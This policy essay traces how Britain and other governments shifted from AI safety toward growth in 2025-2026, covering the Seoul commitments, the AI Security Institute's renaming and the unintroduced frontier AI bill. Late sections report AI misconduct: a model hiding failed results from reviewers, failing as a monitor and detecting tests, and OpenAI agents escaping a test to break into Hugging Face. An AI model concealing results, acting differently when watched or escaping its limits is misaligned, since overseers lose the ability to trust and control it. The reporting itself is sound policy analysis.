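# The Turn from Safety to Innovation in AI Policy outside the United States

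## What governments promised in 2023 and 2024, and how to recognise a retreat

In 2023 governments began to treat the most advanced artificial intelligence as a safety problem. At summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, they warned of severe risks and persuaded leading developers to promise restraint. From early 2025 many of the same governments talked more about growth, investment and keeping up with other countries. France turned the next safety summit into an "AI Action Summit", Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, and the European Union later postponed parts of its AI Act. In the second half of 2026, a series of incidents led Britain to talk about safety again.

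Governments outside the United States have changed their tone in ways that are easy to document, but it is harder to establish whether they also made it advantageous for developers to be less careful. Judging that requires knowing what governments and companies first promised and what would count as going back on it.

### Frontier models and safety frameworks

The promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems developers build on them. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse documents, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models.

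Safeguards are what a developer does to stop its models causing harm. It may train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, test it before release, monitor how customers use it, or limit who can use it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them.

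Most frameworks require a company to act when a model reaches a specified level of capability. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards even during development. Other companies promise less. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight.

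Developers write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. The EU and California have since given the frameworks some legal force, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that 75% of the changes it traced between successive versions weakened or removed a commitment.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They were concerned about both people misusing models and developers losing control of them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They assigned the developers of unusually powerful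 systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

None of this created a legal duty. The signatories also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, wording that would fit a ministerial speech from 2025. A government would therefore have to drop the commitments on safety, not just praise innovation, to abandon what it signed at Bletchley.

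On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met with the main Western AI companies. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that session, participants accepted that frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after release, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders do some of this assessment. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing capability, "depending on their circumstances".

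The companies made their most detailed promises six months later. On 21 May 2024 sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), obliges each company (in honour, since the commitments are voluntary) to:

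- publish a safety framework before the summit in France in early 2025;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether its models have crossed them;
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all, "in the extreme", if it cannot keep them there;
- tell the public how it is carrying all this out.

The wording leaves companies a good deal of discretion. The company itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It takes advice on thresholds from its home government "as appropriate", and it may withhold commercially sensitive information. It may also change its approach as the science develops, provided that it announces the change and gives reasons. A developer that loosens its framework may therefore still be keeping this part of the promise if it does so openly and explains why, but not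 if it does so quietly. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu.

Few people at the time thought promises would be enough. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the companies' promises in the UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Ministers at Seoul also listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as priorities in their own statement, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications hosts. The vocabulary therefore began to shift before 2025, under governments that still described themselves as leaders on AI safety.

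### What a safety institute does

At the Bletchley summit, Britain launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first government body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it the jobs of evaluating models, carrying out research, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. An evaluation is a systematic test of, for example, whether a model can help a criminal break into a network, whether users can get round its refusals, or whether it can deceive the people operating it. In spring 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it to be the second model able to carry out one of the institute's multi-step simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

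AISI has no power to stop a developer from releasing a model. Its founding document describes it as "not a regulator", and it does not certify models as safe. It also depends on developers' voluntary cooperation to examine models before release. Four developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to allow this pre-deployment testing, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs then urged the next government to name any developer that refused and to publish its excuse.

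Other countries copied the model, with different levels of funding. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with such a body by the autumn of 2024 and put the funding at £100 million in Britain, C$50 million in Canada and $10 million in the United States. Unlike the others, the EU's AI Office regulates models as well as testing them. That November, institutes and offices from ten jurisdictions formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) to share research and testing methods.

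Araujo and colleagues think that government status helps institutes get access to unreleased models even when they cannot compel it, because a company that refuses may face stronger enforcement later. If so, an institute's access depends partly on others in government maintaining the threat of enforcement.

### What holds a voluntary promise in place

Voluntary promises have a middling record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the promises they had made to the American government from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for securing model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. The scores count only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so some may have done more than they told the public, particularly on security. The White House had created no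 way to monitor whether companies kept their promises and no penalty for breaking them.

That leaves reputation. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the damage a government suffers when it breaks its word in front of people who care. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of promises between rival states, points out that this damage shrinks when the audience itself seems to gain from the breach. Voters may not punish a leader for cheating a foreign adversary if their own country benefits. The same could plausibly apply to companies, though this is only an analogy. Governments are a large part of the audience for an AI developer's promises, and they are also customers, hosts and potential regulators. If they welcome a breach because it brings faster products or new investment, the developer has less to lose by it.

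Politicians can also press companies to keep their promises. In August 2025 sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises over the late safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The letter carried no sanction, but the company answered the accusation, telling TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model.

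Research on pollution gives firmer evidence that governments affect how well firms restrain themselves. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that American firms cut toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) followed industrial sites under the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Firms were more likely to keep promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. The last result seems a little at odds with the first study. One possible explanation is that a general prospect of regulation leads firms to act, while a promise made under direct threat may be mostly for show. Either way, a government that stops watching firms and stops preparing rules can weaken their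 promises, even if it doesn't reward anyone for breaking them.

### Four places where a retreat can show

A government can retreat from AI safety by changing its words, including speeches, strategies and the names of institutions. It can weaken legal duties by changing what binding rules require, whom they cover or when they take effect. It can reduce the state's capacity by cutting staff, money or access to models. It can also weaken enforcement by making less use of its powers to open investigations, order changes or impose fines.

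What governments say about cutting back a policy can differ from what they do. Gravey and Jordan, in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, studied attempts, many of them highly public, to cut back European environmental law between 1992 and 2016. In 1992 the British government listed 37 directives and regulations it wanted the EU to cut back. Britain and France produced a joint list the next year, and Germany followed with its own. Yet most of the environmental law survived, partly because politicians were only making gestures and partly because they could not assemble a majority. Some of the targeted laws became stricter. Gravey and Jordan also cite research on the United States showing that a government without the votes to change the law can still weaken policy through budget cuts and appointments.

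They also describe a less visible retreat, "dismantling by default", in which politicians leave a policy alone while circumstances change. This is a particular danger with AI because a testing body with the same budget and staff covers less of the problem each year as developers release stronger models more often.

### When lighter safeguards earn a reward

A retreat in any of these places may be bad for safety without rewarding carelessness. A government rewards lighter safeguards only if a developer gets a benefit because of them, such as a contract, access, legal relief or official standing. The test is whether the same developer would have lost that benefit by tightening its safeguards while everything else stayed the same.

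Friendlier language fails this test unless it singles out a developer for being less strict. Favours granted in return for investment fail it too, because a company that builds a data centre would normally have received them with a more cautious model as well. Relief for a whole industry is harder to classify. When a legislature postpones a testing duty by a year, a developer that has already paid for the tests gains little, while one that put them off saves money. That may well encourage other firms to wait. But the developer that delayed would have received the same postponement had it been careful, so the relief weakens the incentive to be safe without rewarding unsafe behaviour.

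A hypothetical case shows how much details can matter. A health ministry wants an AI system to sort patients' letters, and two developers bid. Alder has let its national safety institute test the model and pays staff to watch for misuse, while Birch has done neither. Alder asks for £20 million and Birch asks for £18 million. The ministry considers only price, so it chooses Birch.

If matching Alder's safeguards would have added £1 million to Birch's costs, Birch could have bid £19 million and still won, so its lighter safeguards did not win it the contract. If matching them would have added £3 million, Birch would have bid £21 million and lost, so it won because its safeguards were lighter, even though no official wanted them to be. An outsider who saw only the two prices could not tell which was true, and outsiders often see less than that. Finding no sign that a company gained from lighter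 safeguards is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't.

In the plainest case, the ministry would ask both bidders to switch off their models' refusal to guess a patient's immigration status. Alder would decline and be eliminated, and Birch would agree and win despite its higher price. Anyone with the tender documents could then see that the ministry had paid more for a model without that refusal.

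## Britain renames its AI Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute stopped working on bias and began working more closely with the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. It continued to study the most serious risks, and the government later gave it more money. The new name still looked like part of a retreat from safety, because Britain had declined to sign the closing declaration of the Paris summit earlier that week.

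### What Kyle announced

In the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said he wanted the name to match the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, commit fraud or sexually abuse children. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, whose work would include looking for ways to stop abusers making sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess frontier AI.

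Ministers also cited growth. They expected people to use AI more if they trusted it, and expected wider use to make people better off. They announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same release. Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to take literally because the announcement included a new team.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that other parts of the department would deal with bias. The institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (anyone can download them) or closed. Kyle also cited the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led, on the possibility of danger "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and concluded that Britain should not ignore it. This suggests that he did not want the institute to think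 only about criminals and hostile states.

On the same day, Kyle (2025) gave Parliament a slightly different account in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*. He presented the new name as a better description of "the priorities they have always focussed on". On that account, the institute was not dropping anything, because bias had never been central to its work.

### An older complaint about "safety"

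British politicians had been complaining about the government's idea of safety for at least a year when Kyle spoke, so the change was probably not due only to Donald Trump, who had returned to the White House less than four weeks earlier. In February 2024, under a Conservative government, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee thought that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and that Britain risked falling behind competitors and depending on foreign companies for a critical technology.

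The committee used "narrow" to describe a preoccupation with threats to human existence, which it considered exaggerated. It wanted ministers to pay more attention to cyber-attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. It also wanted more support for start-ups, more computing power, better skills, and a study of whether Britain should have its own language model. Kyle's list of priorities a year later overlaps with this one, particularly on hacking and child abuse. The overlap shows that the case for a rebalancing had support in Britain before Trump's return, though American politics may have affected why Kyle acted in that particular week.

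Along with their advice on growth, the peers called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and warned of regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. They thought catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out, and worried that there might be no early warning.

### Defence work and independence

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of large technology companies, was one of the first critics of the new name. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, objected mainly to the partnership with the defence laboratory. Khlaaf argued that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them, so armed forces that adopt them could make a country less secure. Khlaaf welcomed the signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared that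 officials would carry out superficial checks "under the banner of security" and approve systems before they were ready.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had already defended the name in the press release, saying that the institute had focused on security "from the start" and that its scientists had always evaluated serious risks to the public. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thought the institute was changing its subject, but it doesn't address Khlaaf's concern about whether the testers would be independent enough to give bad news.

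Khlaaf wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships, and the government had just announced one with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. A different unit in the same department handled the partnership, and the agreement doesn't prove that anyone softened a test. But the institute relies on developers' goodwill for access, so it had some reason to avoid offending them both before and after the renaming.

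### How far the work changed

The institute clearly gave up work on bias, at least on paper. Its founding document of 2023 listed biased outputs and discrimination among the harms its evaluations would examine, alongside other effects on society, though Kyle may well have been right that the team's work never centred on bias. Of the alternatives Kyle offered, the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people developing remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on assurance is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. As he described them, neither involves government scientists testing an unreleased frontier model for bias.

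Some work on broader social effects survived. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website featured the institute's large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which *Science* had published. Persuasion is a slightly odd fit with weapons, hacking and crime, although Kyle had also talked about protecting "democratic values", which could include it.

Loss of control is a better test of whether the new name narrowed the institute's remit. In this scenario, a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it, so the harm doesn't depend on a criminal or a foreign enemy. The founding document covered this risk, and the institute kept working on it after February 2025. That December, an MP asked about AI systems that might evade human oversight. Narayan (2025), the minister who replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that many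 experts took the possibility seriously and gave the institute the role of gathering evidence about it. The following month, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords quoted the institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case.

The institute's website also lists alignment and control among the solutions it works on. Alignment research aims to make a model pursue what its developers intend, and control research aims to prevent harm from a model that doesn't. Anyone who wanted the institute to focus only on crime would probably have cut this work first.

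The institute also appears to have followed Kyle's instruction to test models from everywhere. It compared the hacking abilities of leading open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro from China, with those of closed ones. The two Chinese models performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Knowing the gap helps anyone planning defences, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove its refusals.

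The institute's grants are harder to judge. Turner reports in *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* that the institute's first fund under its new name offered researchers £5 million. The fund's subjects included preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, and the second of these is safety in the everyday sense. The government also promoted the fund as a way to increase public confidence and get more of the economy using AI. It was now describing grants in terms of competitiveness, even where the research might have suited the old institute.

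The institute's access to unreleased models improved for a time after the delays of early 2024. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it had been one of only a handful of organisations to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests. It adds that other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and that the institute has drawn skilled people into government despite paying less than companies do.

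The institute's access to models then became less secure, for a reason unrelated to its new name. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. It could do little in the meantime because it had no legal power to demand a model, and the episode may have threatened its work more than anything Kyle announced in Munich.

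The institute reports having over 100 technical staff and says it is growing quickly. In October 2026 ministers promised it another £120 million, on top of the original £100 million. The two sums may cover different numbers of years, so they don't show how fast its annual budget has grown. They also don't separate the crime team from the alignment researchers, and one group could have grown while the other shrank. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the government was running the institute down.

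The emphasis on security explains the crime team, the closer ties with the Home Office and the explicit disclaimer about bias. It also fits the instruction to test foreign and open models. It doesn't explain the continuing research on loss of control or the interruption in access. The renaming also didn't reward developers for lighter safeguards, because companies can expect less attention from the institute than its founders planned whether they do little or a great deal to prevent discrimination.

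### The international network drops the word too

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members remained Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they had refocused on the science of testing to build trust and "support confident adoption" of AI.

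Members discussed that science in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. They also wanted evaluations to cover different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Swahili.

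One question they left open was whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how what is being measured could lead to harm in the real world. If testers found that an AI model was much better at chemistry than the last one, they would learn something about its abilities, but without a risk model they wouldn't know whether it brought an amateur any closer to a weapon. Leaving this question open is less of a problem for a network devoted to measurement than for one devoted to safety.

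Even so, the practical change seems modest, because the network never had authority over developers. Britain, which had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, became the network's coordinator for 2026 and planned to turn the points of agreement into more detailed guidance.

### The Budget of October 2026

By the autumn of 2026 ministers were again willing to use the word "safety". Narayan, now promoting a new biosecurity laboratory, wanted Britain to lead the world "in AI safety and security". The Chancellor, John Healey, set out the main spending plans in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), four days before the Budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported two further security measures on Budget day. Together, the plans and measures come to £479 million if none of the items overlap.

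| Measure | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats; £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing new AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
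| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences, including a £25 million fund for British innovators |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI agents that operate outside their intended controls |
| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools, local authorities and other services |

The institute receives a quarter of this money, and only part of its share will pay for testing models. Most of the rest will help Britain withstand attacks or use AI in its own defence. This spending is sensible if dangerous models will exist anyway, but it puts little pressure on developers to make their models less dangerous. The £40 million unit comes closer to the problem of control, since it will watch for AI agents that have broken out of their limits after companies and public services have deployed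 them.

Healey funded growth as well as safety. Koopman put the whole AI package at more than £700 million, including an extra £60 million for a state fund that invests in British AI companies. The Treasury justified even the security spending partly by saying it would give investors "confidence to build here". Kyle had made much the same case in February 2025, when he told Onwurah that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities without reducing its risks. In these two cases, ministers used talk of growth to defend the institute's work and then to justify funding it, though such talk can also accompany a retreat from safety.

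### The letter of November 2026

The institute's directors gave the clearest account of what they now consider their job in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that people might lose the ability to oversee AI as companies hand more of its development to AI itself. Burnham read passages aloud to a committee of senior MPs the next day. One of the MPs published a transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), which includes the directors' definition of recursive self-improvement as AI building more capable AI without human involvement. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the directors thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

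The argument depends on AI systems taking over more of the research, which speeds up development and leaves less time to assess each new model, while people become less able to monitor those systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the letter's evidence that AI is taking over more of the research. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

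On monitoring, the directors could draw on the institute's own tests. Faisal reports that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. The model also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). If companies rely on models like this to check one another, giving them more information may make the checking worse. In 85% of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that someone was examining it. That is a problem for the institute, which relies mainly on testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere.

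The directors stated flatly that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They were far more guarded in their forecast, believing, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. A lack of evidence that safeguards will work does not prove that they will fail, and the directors did not claim that it does, but it is a weak basis for letting development run ahead of safeguards.

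No part of this argument depends on criminals or hostile states. Twenty-one months after Kyle took "safety" out of the institute's name, its leaders were warning the prime minister about alignment and loss of control, and Burnham responded by seeking an international agreement to keep humans in charge. The institute's work is also expanding into technical standards, which Kyle's announcement did not mention. Part of the new £120 million will pay for them, and the institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 December.

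## Britain's frontier AI bill, promised and not introduced

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Ministers then planned a law requiring those companies to hand over models for testing, so that the AI Security Institute would no longer depend on their voluntary cooperation. By early December 2026 they had not introduced it. The prime minister was by then warning that AI might escape human control, but the only bill he offered was about cyber security.

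### How the bill slipped

The King's Speech, read by the monarch at the start of each session of Parliament, sets out the laws the government plans to pass. In the July 2024 speech, the government restated its manifesto promise cautiously, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The planned bill would not have applied to most businesses that use AI. It would have covered a few developers, several of which had already agreed voluntarily to pre-deployment testing.

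In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in step with Donald Trump's new administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month Kyle also renamed the institute, and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. The delay probably mattered more to developers than either decision, because it spared them a legal duty.

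In June 2025 Kyle promised a wider bill covering copyright as well as safety. This tied a fairly simple duty on a few developers to a long dispute over whether AI companies may train models on other people's work without permission. The King's Speech of May 2026 included neither this bill nor the narrower one.

Ministers did pursue other laws that touch on AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a transcript of evidence from February, records that they were seeking powers in a crime bill to bring more chatbots under Britain's online safety law. In July the business minister, Blair McDougall, told MPs about a Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He expected regulators to make heavy use of its "sandboxes"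 for AI, which let a company try out a product under adapted rules while a regulator watches. The government was therefore willing to legislate against particular harms and to help businesses experiment, but not yet to regulate frontier models.

### The case for doing without a law

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the fullest official defence of this position in two appearances before parliamentary committees. In February 2026 he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that existing laws on privacy, data protection and equality apply to AI just as they do to older statistical methods. Regulators mostly check products for compliance after release, and he presented the institute's voluntary testing as the check before release. When an MP asked whether ministers would give the institute a basis in law, Narayan said he had "seen no reason to suggest" that it needed reform to improve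 its access to models, but that he would keep the question under review.

Narayan was less convincing on whether existing laws were enough. A committee of MPs had asked in 2023 for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had since promised to legislate to fill any gaps. When Chi Onwurah asked whether anyone had completed the analysis, Narayan said he had not seen one that covered AI as a whole. He could name one gap his department had found, concerning chatbots, but could not speak for regulators outside the department. Kendall's promise means less if nobody is looking for gaps across government. Three regulators had also told the committee that none of them had the power to keep a new AI product off the market.

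In July Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, pressed Narayan on the institute's lack of legal power. Narayan replied that the outcome mattered more than the mechanism. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had used a law to see models before their release. Britain was the only country outside the United States that saw the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in advance. He told the Business and Trade Committee that it had achieved this through "capability, not statute", meaning that the companies cooperated because the institute's staff were good at the work. He didn't rule out legislation, but he wanted anyone proposing a change to show that it would work better.

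This argument is serious because a company under a legal duty might hand over the minimum or keep its best models out of Britain, while one that values the institute's findings has a reason to share more. But Narayan treated law and expertise as alternatives, and the institute would keep its scientists if Parliament gave them a right of access.

Maynard also had evidence that the voluntary arrangement was under strain. The institute could not verify how well the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, and it had so little time to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it produced only interim results. Narayan disputed the suggestion that the institute had failed to evaluate these models and offered the committee more detail. He accepted that Britain could not stop their release. He added that it could not stop capable Chinese models that anyone can download either, so the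 country had to prepare for dangerous AI and could not simply contain it.

That is true of models that people can download, but the developers of closed models sell access to British customers and could lose that business. Narayan thought Britain's options were limited because the leading companies were not incorporated in Britain and did not train their models there. But he had pointed out in February that many of the teams behind Google's Gemini models work in London. Britain has some leverage over these companies, though much less than the United States has.

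Narayan himself called Britain's access "very tenuous". Maynard worried that it depended on Trump, whose next move nobody could predict.

### Seventeen days without access

The US had already set a precedent on 12 June 2026, when its Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after Anthropic unveiled them. Anthropic then took both models down for everyone. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let it find, and potentially exploit, weaknesses in software. By 1 July Fable 5 was widely available again, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organisations. OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request.

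In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. An unnamed official told Politico that these were American companies and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

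On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. Earlier that month it had also withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI declined to comment, and it is unclear whether it withheld anything.

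On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had relented after private lobbying by Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 17-day gap in access matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared.

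The bill would have helped only in part. An Act of Parliament cannot make the American government release a model, and a company facing a British duty and a conflicting White House request might well obey the White House. But Parliament could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Companies would then have had to delay their British launches until the institute had tested their models, which would have given them a commercial reason to argue Britain's case in Washington. Without such a law, withholding a model from the institute carried no legal penalty, and Narayan had to ask for access as a favour.

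He got access back fairly quickly, which may reflect the value the Americans place on the institute's work. His July explanation still looks incomplete, because the institute was no less capable in late September than in the summer, yet it lost access.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

MPs already had a more alarming reason to ask for a law. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

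In a House of Commons letter to Narayan dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah described the break-in and asked what companies had to report after such an incident, how confident ministers were in developers' own tests, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The last question concerned the central point of the government's case, because the break-in happened during a test at OpenAI, which had signed the voluntary Seoul commitments and cooperated with the institute.

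Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a dedicated AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It also wanted a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI and strong sanctions for organisations that damage people's rights. The committee had begun its inquiry a year before the break-in, and much of its evidence concerned other problems, such as sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. It objected that developers had too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a risk. The government had two months to respond.

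This was a much broader bill than Labour had promised in 2024. A law against discrimination by AI systems would not necessarily give the institute access to an unreleased model, and a testing requirement for a few developers would do little for a worker flagged for discipline by an algorithm. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Growing demand for a bill may have made agreement harder, because supporters wanted different things from it.

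Narayan spoke at Imperial College London on 12 October, the day after the news that access had returned. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. He said that laws passed before 1833 to protect children in factories had little effect because the state could not enforce them. Parliament then created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued from this that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The example also supports giving the AI Security Institute legal powers, since the institute has experts but no right to see a model, while an Act of Parliament gave the factory inspectors their powers, including the right to enter a mill.

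Butcher reports that ministers planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that companies running critical infrastructure would have to tell the authorities more about AI-related security breaches. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the institute, warned at about the same time that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models, a weakness that better reporting by infrastructure companies would not fix.

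### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long inquiry into AI on 13 October. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the institute and government officials.

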